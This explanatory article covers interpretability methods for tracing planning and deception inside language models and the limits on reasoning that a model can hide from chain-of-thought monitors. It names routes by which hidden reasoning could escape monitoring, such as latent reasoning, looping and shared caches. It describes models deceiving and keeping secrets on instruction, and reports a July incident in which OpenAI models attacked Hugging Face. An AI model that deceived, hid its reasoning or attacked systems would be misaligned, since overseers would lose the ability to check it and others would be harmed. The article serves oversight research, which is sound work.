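# Tracing information flow inside AI models to detect planning and deception

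## How does information move inside a language model, and how can it be traced?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them what procedure they carry out. Interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Much of it concerns information flow, meaning the routes by which information in one part of a model's computation affects a later part.

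Researchers would particularly like to trace planning and deception this way because outputs alone reveal them poorly. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) that a carefully made lie can look just like an honest answer. A plan that a model never writes down also doesn't show in the text until the model reaches the step it planned. The model's internals should contain more evidence, because a plan has to exist somewhere before the step it shapes, and a model can hardly lie, rather than make a mistake, unless something in it represents the statement as false.

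### A grid of positions and layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its computation can be pictured as a grid. Columns are positions in the text, with the earliest on the left. Rows are layers, from the input at the bottom to the output at the top. Each cell contains a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for that position after that layer. In a large model, each hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

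Each layer adds something to the hidden state it receives from below. Huan and colleagues write the step as

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l, a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and m is the contribution of its MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. Since layers add rather than replace, something that an early layer wrote can stay readable many layers further up.

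Only the attention term brings in information from other positions. An attention head scores earlier positions, never later ones, for their relevance to the current one. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, then uses the weights to mix information from those positions into the current one. The model converts the final hidden state at the top of the newest column into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits are converted into probabilities, which the software uses to draw the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token.

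*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the routes through this grid as steps "up" and "right". Suppose a piece of information first appears at layer 20 of position 10. It can reach layer 21 at position 10, or at any later position whose heads attend to position 10, and from there the layers above. It cannot reach layer 5 of position 11, because the heads in layer 5 read only the output of layer 4. Information can return to the bottom of the grid only when the model writes a token, which enters the first layer as input at the next position. The model uses this route repeatedly when it writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that it produces before its answer and then reads back.

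A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits back into the model, while the hidden state that produced it contains thousands of numbers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that this limit creates an incentive to pack as much information as possible into each token.

A language model can draw on its earlier computation when it produces a new token, because later positions can attend to the hidden states of earlier ones. A plan could therefore form at the end of one line of verse and influence the last word of the next without ever appearing in the text. The number of layers limits how many successive steps this can involve, since information moves up a layer each time it passes from one position to another. Researchers call the longest run of sequential computation that doesn't pass through readable text a system's opaque serial depth.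 Some designs loosen the layer limit, including models that feed their last hidden state straight back in as input and text-diffusion models, which revise many tokens together over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines text diffusion.

### What counts as planning, lying and strategic deception

A researcher who finds a future word in a hidden state has shown that the information is present, but needs a further experiment to show that the model uses it. Showing that this use amounts to planning or deceit also requires a definition of those terms.

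Planning means computing something about later steps and using it to shape the present one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for it. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a context into which the word fits (backward planning). Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that continues with "an" because "accountant" is coming meets both conditions. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may well represent Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This may meet the first condition but not the second, because the model would have written "is" anyway. Hanna and Ameisen consider predictability even weaker evidence of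 planning, since a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting in twos takes no plan.

Other researchers define planning differently. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that some internal feature encode a future token and that suppressing the feature change that token. These two requirements alone would count the Texas case as planning. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) say that a good planner must look ahead and also be branch-aware, which means that it keeps several possible continuations under consideration before committing to one.

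A model lies when it states something it holds to be false, unlike in hallucination, where it produces a falsehood without any such conflict. Huan and colleagues measure lying by asking questions whose answers the model knows, giving it an instruction or incentive to answer falsely, and recording how much probability it withholds from the truth, 1 − P(truth | lying intent). The evidence that the model "knows" an answer is that it answers correctly when asked plainly. This evidence is reasonable but can mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model treats as true, in which case contradictory answers in two contexts might both be sincere.

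Strategic deception is causing a false belief in someone because this serves one of the model's goals. True statements can deceive, as when a sales assistant mentions only a product's strengths, and a false statement may mislead nobody, as when a model names the wrong capital of Australia because the user asked for a wrong answer. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish levels of deception using cases from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by the shape of its body. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe, and would play differently against an opponent who reasoned differently. Only the poker player's level is strategic. Smith and colleagues place at the reflex level a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, because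 it probably learned a response to the name and has no aim concerning Alice's beliefs. Showing that a model deceives strategically requires varying what the target believes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

*AI Deception* (2025) tries to define deception without referring to intentions. On its functional definition, a signal is deceptive if it reliably produces a false belief in the receiver, the receiver acts on that belief, and the sender stands to gain. Deception in this sense is easier to observe, but the definition also includes some of the reflex cases. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, use a loose definition that counts it as deception when a model withholds information because a user explicitly told it to. On the stricter definition, this looks more like obedience. Results about "deception" inside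 models are hard to compare without knowing which definition the experimenters used.

A model may also be capable of any of these things but seldom do them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists what strategic deception requires: a representation of the model's own situation (such as whether it is being tested), selection of actions by their expected consequences, and a representation of what others believe. It regards the capability as already documented and the conditions under which models use it as the open question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring such tendencies on their own scale, and finds that systems with similar capabilities but different tendencies, such as risk aversion, differ predictably in task performance. Tracing a model that was told to lie can therefore reveal the mechanism it uses to lie, but gives almost no information about how often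 it lies unprompted.

### Statistical dependence

The gentlest way to trace information is to record two parts of a computation over many texts and ask whether they vary together. Mutual information expresses the answer in bits. For two variables A and B,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, p(a, b) is how often the pair occurs, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each value occurs on its own. If A and B are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) · p(b), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

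Take the smallest interesting case. Let A be a yes-or-no summary of a model's hidden state at the end of a line of verse, and B a yes-or-no property of the word that ends the next line. Suppose both are "no" in 40% of cases and both "yes" in another 40%, while each of the two mismatches makes up 10%. Each variable is then "yes" half the time, so p(a) · p(b) is 0.25 for every pair, and

I = 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25)

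I ≈ 0.542 − 0.264 ≈ 0.28 bits.

Someone who guesses B without seeing A is right half the time, and someone who has seen A is right 80% of the time. Although 80% accuracy looks high, seeing A removes little more than a quarter of the 1 bit of uncertainty about B.

Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, and re-encoding the variables reversibly doesn't change it. It is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable is the cause and which the effect. In the example, the rhyme word that ends the first line could influence both A and B without either influencing the other. Mutual information is also hard to estimate by counting, because lists of thousands of numbers almost never repeat. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and count those. The result depends on the choice of codes (it cannot exceed the logarithm of their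 number), so they compare values within one experiment and don't interpret any single value as an amount of planning. Their results are also averages over a dataset, so they can show that a model's early computation carries information about later steps on a certain kind of task, but not what happened in one particular answer.

Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so the hidden states of an upper layer, taken together, cannot contain more information about anything than the input text did. The layers change the form of that information. A crossword clue contains its answer, in a sense, and solving it puts the answer in a form one can write down. Methods for reading hidden states look for this change of form.

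### Reading hidden states out

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from a model's hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs the model over many texts, saves the hidden states at a chosen layer and position, labels each with the property, and fits the classifier to part of the data. The classifier's score on the rest shows how well the property can be read from the hidden states. Most probes are linear, meaning they only multiply the hidden state by a table of weights and add a constant, so a high score means the information can be extracted with little computation.

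In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and let them write the second. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final rhyming word from a single earlier hidden state, then tested the probes on another 200. The probes did well from the line break, which came about eight tokens before the rhyme on average. On ordinary prose, the same kind of probe did no better at a distance of eight tokens than guessing from word frequencies. This comparison is evidence against the possibility that hidden states routinely contain the next several words.

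A persistent worry about probes is that the classifier itself learns, so its score may not reflect only what the model represents. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that a score can depend on the probe's size, the amount of data and the training settings, and that a probe can rely on a superficial cue that correlates with the property. For example, in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny models on strings of nested brackets. Their probe for nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67 on familiar strings. When they fitted it on short strings and tested it on long ones, the correlation fell to 0.18, although the model still closed the brackets almost perfectly.

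The logit lens requires no training. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model, converts it into vocabulary scores, a step the model normally performs only after its last layer, and lists the resulting tokens. Repeating this at each layer shows candidates for the next word appearing and replacing one another. Huan and colleagues used it this way to follow the formation of false answers in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Because the conversion fits the hidden states of the last layer, it may turn information held in a different form at a middle layer into noise. An unreadable result is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. A readable result shows that a word is available at that layer, but Sharma and colleagues stress that this does not establish that the prediction depends on it.

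### Changing the computation

Causal interventions test whether a model's output depends on a particular part of its computation. The researcher changes that part during the forward pass, lets the rest run, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run.

The simplest change is to set a component's output to zero. To find which parts of a model contribute to a behaviour, researchers zero each candidate in turn over many prompts that elicit the behaviour, and look for the component whose removal most raises the probability of the opposite behaviour. Huan and colleagues searched the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B this way. Zeroing is a crude method. A component may never output zero in normal operation, and if the model stops lying only because it no longer makes sense, the result is not evidence about lying. Careful experimenters therefore remove random components of the same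 size for comparison and check that the output stays well formed.

Activation patching, which swaps hidden states between two runs, disrupts the model less because the inserted values are ones the model really produces. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrate it on a transformer that counts shapes in images, where each position is a patch of the image. The model answers 2 for an image containing a square and a rectangle, and 1 for a second image without the rectangle. They save the hidden states of both runs, copy the one at the rectangle's position in the first run into the same position and layer of the second, and let the computation finish. In an early layer, this changes the answer to 2. In the middle layers, swapping the hidden state of the square, which both images contain, also changed the count, so by that depth the square's hidden state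 must have taken up some information about the total. Repeating the swap for every layer and position produces a map of where the information that determines the answer is located at each stage.

Researchers can also cut a single connection by blocking attention, which means setting a head's weight on one earlier position to zero so that no information travels along that link. Everything else is left in place. Sharma and colleagues did this in their bracket models, where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Cutting the link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale of 0 to 1, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014. Huan and colleagues use the same method to find which words of a prompt contribute to a lie.

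Attention weights record which tokens each head attends to, but they are an unreliable guide to influence, according to Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, because different patterns of attention can lead to the same prediction. A head may put a large weight on a token whose contents hardly affect the result. Xu and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a gradient, which measures how much the model's error at the current token would change if that weight changed slightly, and take the absolute value of the product. This comes closer to measuring influence and takes much less computation than cutting every link in turn. But it describes the effect of a very small change on one prediction, and the scores get noisy along a lengthy chain of thought, so Xu and colleagues average them over whole reasoning steps.

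Interventions can miss a route that carries information, because models often have spare routes and cutting one then changes little. In a small grammar experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained the same network from four random starting points. In three of them, blocking one link in the upper layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also carried part of the information through the lower layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when both links were blocked. Ma and Rui similarly saw no measurable effect from replacing the output of any single attention head in Gemma-3-27B, but replacing five together redirected the rhyme in 46% of samples.

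A positive result shows that something at that spot matters, but not what it is. Deleting a head that only marks the end of a line would ruin a rhyme just as surely as deleting one that carries the rhyming sound. Huang and Chang note that, without a probe, their own swaps cannot show whether the transplanted hidden state carried the count or some intermediate signal leading to it.

### Attribution graphs

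Attribution graphs attempt to show the whole route at once, with readable labels on the way. The obstacle is that single numbers in a hidden state rarely stand for anything one can name. Researchers therefore train transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that receives the same input as one of the model's MLPs and learns to reproduce its output through a very wide middle layer:

z = f(W₁h + b₁), output ≈ W₂z + b₂

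Here h is the input, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned. Training keeps almost all entries of z at zero for any given text. Each entry is a feature, which ideally responds to only one concept. People name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises.

For a particular prompt, the graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output logits. Each arrow between nodes is labelled with the amount by which the first directly increases the second. In Hanna and Ameisen's graph of the financial-records sentence in Alibaba's Qwen-3 14B, the words of the prompt activate features for "accountant", these activate features that promote "a" or "an", and those raise the score of "an". To test this interpretation, they set the planning features to zero, and the model became less likely to write "an". On examples where a model had got the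 article wrong, multiplying the planning features by five made the right one much more likely, while multiplying random features did not. Zeroing or amplifying the planning features made little difference where the right article was "a", which the models tend to write by default, so these features matter mainly when the right article is "an".

The arrows are exact only because the algorithm holds the attention patterns and certain scaling factors fixed at their values from the original run. The graph can therefore trace what a head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. If the decisive event in a deception were a shift of attention away from an inconvenient fact, an attribution graph could show the consequences but omit the shift itself. The transcoder is also an approximation, each graph covers a single prompt, and a person has to name the features.

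Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it, over 100 prompts. Starting from words like "hidden" and "confidential" in the graphs, they followed the arrows by hand towards the output, collected features related to secrecy, and kept the 112 that could reverse the model's response when adjusted. Turning down the ten most frequent of these made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it, which is strong evidence that the features are involved. Turning them up made 21% of the revealing responses secretive, but it also made half of the secretive ones revealing, the opposite of the intended effect. Amplifying the features that much may disturb the model more than it adds secrecy, but they tried only one strength.

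### Information that a probe can read and the model does not use

Ma and Rui's experiments with rhyming couplets give the clearest example of information that is present at one position in a model but not used from there. In the largest models they tested from three families (Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B), a probe could read the coming rhyme far better at the line break than at the positions just after it. From the probe results alone, all three models seem to set up a rhyme before starting the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B ended the line on the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the most sensitive layer, though that estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the swap had almost no effect at any layer, but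 swapping the hidden state at the rhyme word at the end of line one did redirect them.

Attention heads probably copy some of the information from the rhyme word to the line break, where a probe can detect it, but these two models use the original at the rhyme word when they reach the end of the second line. A monitor that watched only the line break would therefore detect a copy that doesn't affect what the models write next.

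Probes can also succeed where swaps have no effect. In Huang and Chang's counting model, probes recovered the total from the object positions in the last layers with more than 90% accuracy, but swaps there did not change the answer. Probes could barely read the total from the middle layers, where swaps did change the answer. A search guided by probe scores would therefore have picked the wrong layers.

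How confidently one can say that a model does not use some information depends on where that information is deleted. Sharma and colleagues deleted the directions in the hidden state from which their probe read nesting depth, and accuracy on the harder bracket tasks did not change. But when they removed probe-aligned directions inside the attention head's matching step, where it compares the current position with earlier ones, its attention to the correct bracket dropped by between 0.78 and 0.89. These directions apparently do help the head find the correct bracket.

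In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the features that a truth probe reads. Their probe detects whether a statement is true while Gemma-2-9B follows an instruction to answer deceptively. They split the hidden state into 16,384 features and made two rankings, one by how heavily the probe weights each feature and one by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. Twelve features were in the top hundred of both. Deleting features from both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features weighted heavily only by the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap narrowed to about 12% against 8.5%, so the ordering seems more reliable than the size of the gap. Almost all the flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts, so removing the shared features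 changed the model's answers without making it honest.

A probe can recover the right answer from a model that answers wrongly, but this does not show where the model lost the information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model picked the wrong value from its context, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, and takes this as support for information that is present but not used. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains why such a comparison proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model always picks the first of two options, while the score it gives the second reveals exactly which answer is correct. A probe would be right on every one of the model's errors, but the information would have reached the output scores and been lost only when the model picked the option with the higher score. Showing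 that it was lost earlier would require comparing how well the hidden state and the output scores each predict the right answer on the same trials, and even a difference there would not show that the loss caused the mistake.

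## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

A transformer's layers limit how many steps it can take in a row before it writes a token. Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models therefore have to reason in writing on hard tasks. If they are right, a developer who reads the chain of thought will see at least part of any long calculation, including one about how to mislead the developer.

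Suppose someone describes five cups in a row and a long series of swaps to a model, then asks where each cup ended up. The natural method is to update the arrangement after each swap, and every update needs the result of the one before. With enough swaps, the model runs out of layers and has to write down the current arrangement before it can continue. A wider model could keep track of more cups, but extra width doesn't help with steps that must be done in order.

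The argument does not define a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a measure from complexity theory rather than the more obvious count of layers, because there is no agreed definition of a layer. A normalisation operation might count as its own layer or as part of another, and an attention layer performs more operations in sequence than a multiplication by a table of weights.

### Circuit depth

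A circuit, in this theory, is a network of simple operations called gates, joined by wires that never loop back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers (by adding, multiplying or taking the larger, for example) and gates that apply a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Many different circuits can compute the same function f, and the circuit depth of f is that of the shallowest:

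Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path in C)

If every gate had its own processor, depth would be the computation's running time. Adding eight numbers requires seven additions but only depth 3, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes depth log₂ n, rounded up. The definition also limits the size of the circuit, which may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without that limit, an enormous lookup table could replace almost any calculation and make it look shallow.

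Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit has a single input, so it needs one multiplication and one replacement step, which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit has four inputs. Multiplying takes 1, adding four numbers takes 2 and the replacement step takes 1, which makes 4.
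- The output multiplies four inputs (1) and adds them (2), which makes 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 24 multiplications, but only three of them lie on any one path. Nine is an upper bound, since another circuit for the same function might be shallower. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is infeasible, so all the figures for language models are upper bounds too.

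Opaque serial depth is the greatest circuit depth between readable points, which in an ordinary language model are the written tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs 10,000 forward passes in sequence, but its opaque serial depth is still that of a single pass.

### The numbers for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the text.

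| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | At the longest text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4370 + 8 · log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6036 + 10 · log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8482 + 16 · log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11322 + 20 · log₂ T | 11,662 |

The 1B model has 26 layers, each made up of an attention part and an MLP. One layer costs

45 + 7 · log₂ D + 2 · log₂ H + log₂ M + 2 · log₂ T

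where D is the length of a hidden state (1,152 numbers), H is the length of the lists that an attention head compares (256) and M is the width of the MLP (6,912). Rounded up, the three logarithms are 11, 8 and 13. In 22 of the layers, the heads can look back over only 512 tokens, so log₂ T is 9 and the layer costs 169. The other four see the whole text and cost 151 + 2 · log₂ T each. Reading in a token and producing the output scores adds 48. The sum is 22 × 169 + 4 × 151 + 48 = 4,370, plus 8 · log₂ T. The longest text the model accepts has 32,768 tokens, and log₂ of that is 15, so the bound comes to 4370 + 8 × 15 = 4,490.

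The length of the text hardly affects the bound, which would be 4,450 at 1,024 tokens. Each gate does one small piece of arithmetic, and a step of reasoning in the everyday sense would take a great many gates, so 4,490 gates would amount to far fewer than 4,490 thoughts. The bound limits what the model could do between tokens, but it isn't evidence that the model does anything that elaborate.

Growth rates are more informative than single values because they show what happens when developers change the design. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of a hidden state, T the number of tokens and R the number of reasoning steps. The last column applies each rate to a hypothetical model with 60 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers, 65,536 tokens and 10,000 reasoning steps. The rates leave out constant factors, so only the rough ratios between rows are meaningful.

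| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in tokens | L · (log T + log D) | 1,680 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) · log D | 790,000 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L · R · (log T + log D) | 16.8 million |
| Opaque memory that persists across uses | no limit in terms of L, T and D | – |

A recurrent network passes a state from each token to the next and updates it with new computation each time, so the path of unwritten computation can grow with every token. Continuous latent reasoning feeds the last hidden state back into the model in place of a written token. If nobody can read these hidden states, each reasoning step adds a whole forward pass to the path. A model with opaque memory can store hidden states, retrieve them in a later conversation, process them further and store them again, so there is no limit to how much unseen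 work can go into one stored item.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes such bounds automatically, giving results about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which each layer contains many MLPs side by side and uses only a few of them for each token. The model had about 11 billion active weights and a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B from the same program. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. Their model also has 28 layers rather than 48 and hidden states about half as long, and its bound is for a text of 512 tokens rather than 128,000. Scaling Gemma's bound by the number of layers alone would reduce it to about 6,600, though the mixture-of-experts design may well let developers use fewer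 layers.

### What counts as readable

All these figures depend on the assumption that written tokens are readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave whoever does the calculation to judge whether they are. They suggest asking whether someone who sees only the tokens can answer questions about how the model reached its answer. They also suggest asking how far training pushed the tokens towards resembling human text rather than just being useful.

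Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, proposes a more definite rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, partly so that companies could report the depth of their models. A written step counts as readable if the model meets three conditions. It must have started from pre-training on human material, so that its outputs were originally samples of such material. It must not have gained new outputs with no human meaning, such as invented symbols or continuous lists of numbers. Nobody may have modified it to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Redwood Research adds that these conditions rule out adjusting the tokens in training by passing error signals back through them, as is done with hidden states.

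This rule is deliberately lenient. It counts a chain of thought as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish, because Redwood Research wants a measure that a company can calculate before it trains the model. Low depth by this rule therefore guarantees only that the reasoning passes through tokens that once had ordinary meanings. The rule is stricter than Google DeepMind's in another respect. Some experimental models feed back a weighted blend of several candidate tokens instead of a single chosen token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable, but Redwood Research would not. For a model that reasons in 1,000 such steps, the two rules give depths that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

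For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

depth ≈ layers × (4 · ⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this comes to 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful count by Redwood Research gives 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model, although both treat its tokens as readable. The difference comes from the gates. Redwood Research lets a gate compute any function at all of two 32-bit values, so a multiplication, an addition and the function that follows can merge into one. It packs two 16-bit numbers into one value, and it calculates normalisation factors alongside the other work where Google DeepMind's calculation puts them in sequence. A depth of 5,000 under one definition would therefore be a different sort of model from a depth of 5,000 under the other. For models with secret designs,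 Redwood Research suggests reporting depth as a multiple of that of a public model, with both calculated the same way.

By Redwood Research's measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights. From this, Redwood Research estimates that ordinary scaling multiplies depth by about 1.22 a year, doubling it every three to four years. Taking 1,000 latent reasoning steps would multiply a model's depth by 1,000 at once.

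The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores high largely because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation procedures, which add 12,200 to its depth across all layers. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and contains nothing learned, so it could not hide any reasoning. Redwood Research acknowledges this as a flaw in its definition, which measures the length of a path but not how much happens along it.

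Circuit depth also depends on the function a model computes, rather than on how the hardware runs it. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally runs as a recurrent network, passing a hidden state from token to token. But a mathematically equivalent calculation can be done mostly in parallel, so Mamba's circuit depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. The table's rate for recurrent networks applies to designs with no such parallel equivalent.

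### Looped transformers and shared caches

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sixty layers run twice give about the same depth as 120 layers run once, but need only half as many weights. Running the looped layers k times multiplies their depth by k. A developer may loop a small model to match the depth of a larger one, so a looped model is not necessarily deeper than an ordinary one. But looping makes depth much easier to add, because the developer only has to raise k.

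A looped model does its looping within the computation of a single token. It then writes that token, reads it back and starts on the next, so it can keep as long a chain of thought as any other model. Continuous latent reasoning instead replaces the written steps with hidden states. Redwood Research describes hybrid designs that write ordinary tokens while passing hidden states along a parallel route. Such a model could produce a fluent chain of thought and still have a very large opaque serial depth.

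A looped model's opaque serial depth also depends on how it stores its past work. When a transformer generates text, it caches what its attention heads will need from each earlier position, with a separate slot for each layer. In an ordinary model, each layer reads only its own slots. A looped model needs slots for every repetition to do the same, but some designs reuse slots to save memory. Suppose a model makes ten passes through its looped layers for each token but has slots for only five. The sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored. At the next token, the first pass reads what the sixth pass stored at the previous position. Information has moved from a late stage of the computation to an early one without going through a written token. This can happen again at each new position, adding up to five passes each time, so the opaque serial depth of the whole answer grows with its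 length. The model still has to write tokens to get new positions, but those tokens could be filler.

This would invalidate the argument that long reasoning must go through the text, even though no single token takes more than ten passes. To rule it out, a developer would need to disclose both the number of loops and how the cache works.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", another name for looping, in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released two days later. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). "Neuralese" is researchers' name for reasoning in a form that people can't read.

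Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph of Astra and the company's other frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. He did not deny the looping. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. Pachocki also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architecture, as quoted in *Astra* (Reece, 2026).

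The critics objected mainly to the direction OpenAI was taking. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, pointed to the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators had few ways to work out what the models had done, and one of them was reading their chains of thought. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further.

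Some coverage made the change sound larger than the evidence supports. Kahn writes that part of the model's chain of thought is no longer expressed in natural language, and *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a popular explainer, describes a model that sends its thoughts back to the first layer instead of writing them on a scratchpad. Both descriptions fit continuous latent reasoning better than looping within a token. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, leaves open whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought. Hashim says more carefully that a looped model can do more computation internally and so has less need to write out intermediate steps.

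If Pachocki's figure is accurate and measures the right thing, it rules out the worst case, a model that reasons in its hidden states for thousands of steps, because such a model would be thousands of times deeper than GPT-4. But a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's could still be a large increase over more recent models. Redwood Research notes that open models had hardly grown deeper since GPT-4, and thinks it plausible that OpenAI's own models before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4 or even somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, which at Redwood Research's estimated rate would be three to six years of ordinary growth in one release. Pachocki also doesn't specify whether the depth refers to one token or to a whole answer, and with a shared cache these could be very different.

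In its own tests, OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Greater depth might be part of the reason, but Redwood Research considers the cause unclear.

### What models manage without a chain of thought

A model's depth limits what it can work out without writing anything down. To test what models actually do within that limit, researchers remove the chain of thought and measure how much accuracy remains. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines such experiments with theorems about what should happen.

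A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Any procedure that runs a model a fixed number of times is therefore a "shallow" circuit, one whose depth doesn't grow with the input. The paper defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit of reasonable size can reach on it, and proves three results that hold however a transformer was trained.

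If someone replaces the chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler, accuracy drops to the ceiling or lower. Nor can a shallow procedure write a good substitute. If η is the average distance between the substitute chains and the model's own, where 0 means that they have the same distribution and 1 that they never overlap, then

accuracy of the model − ceiling ≤ η

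so a model far above the ceiling must write chains that no shallow procedure can imitate closely. Finally, since the model produces its answer in one pass after the chain ends, a shallow circuit could read the answer from the question and the finished chain. None of these results requires the chain to be honest or even intelligible to people. The serial work has to pass through the tokens, but the tokens could carry it in a private code.

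To test the theory, the researchers chose a task much like the cups example. The model receives a series of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole series. Complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that shallow circuits do no better than guessing on long inputs, which would put the ceiling at 1/60, or about 0.0167. The researchers trained small transformers to write the running result after each rearrangement, and these models were always right at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy dropped to between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, with rewards only for the final answer, fell to the guessing rate as well.

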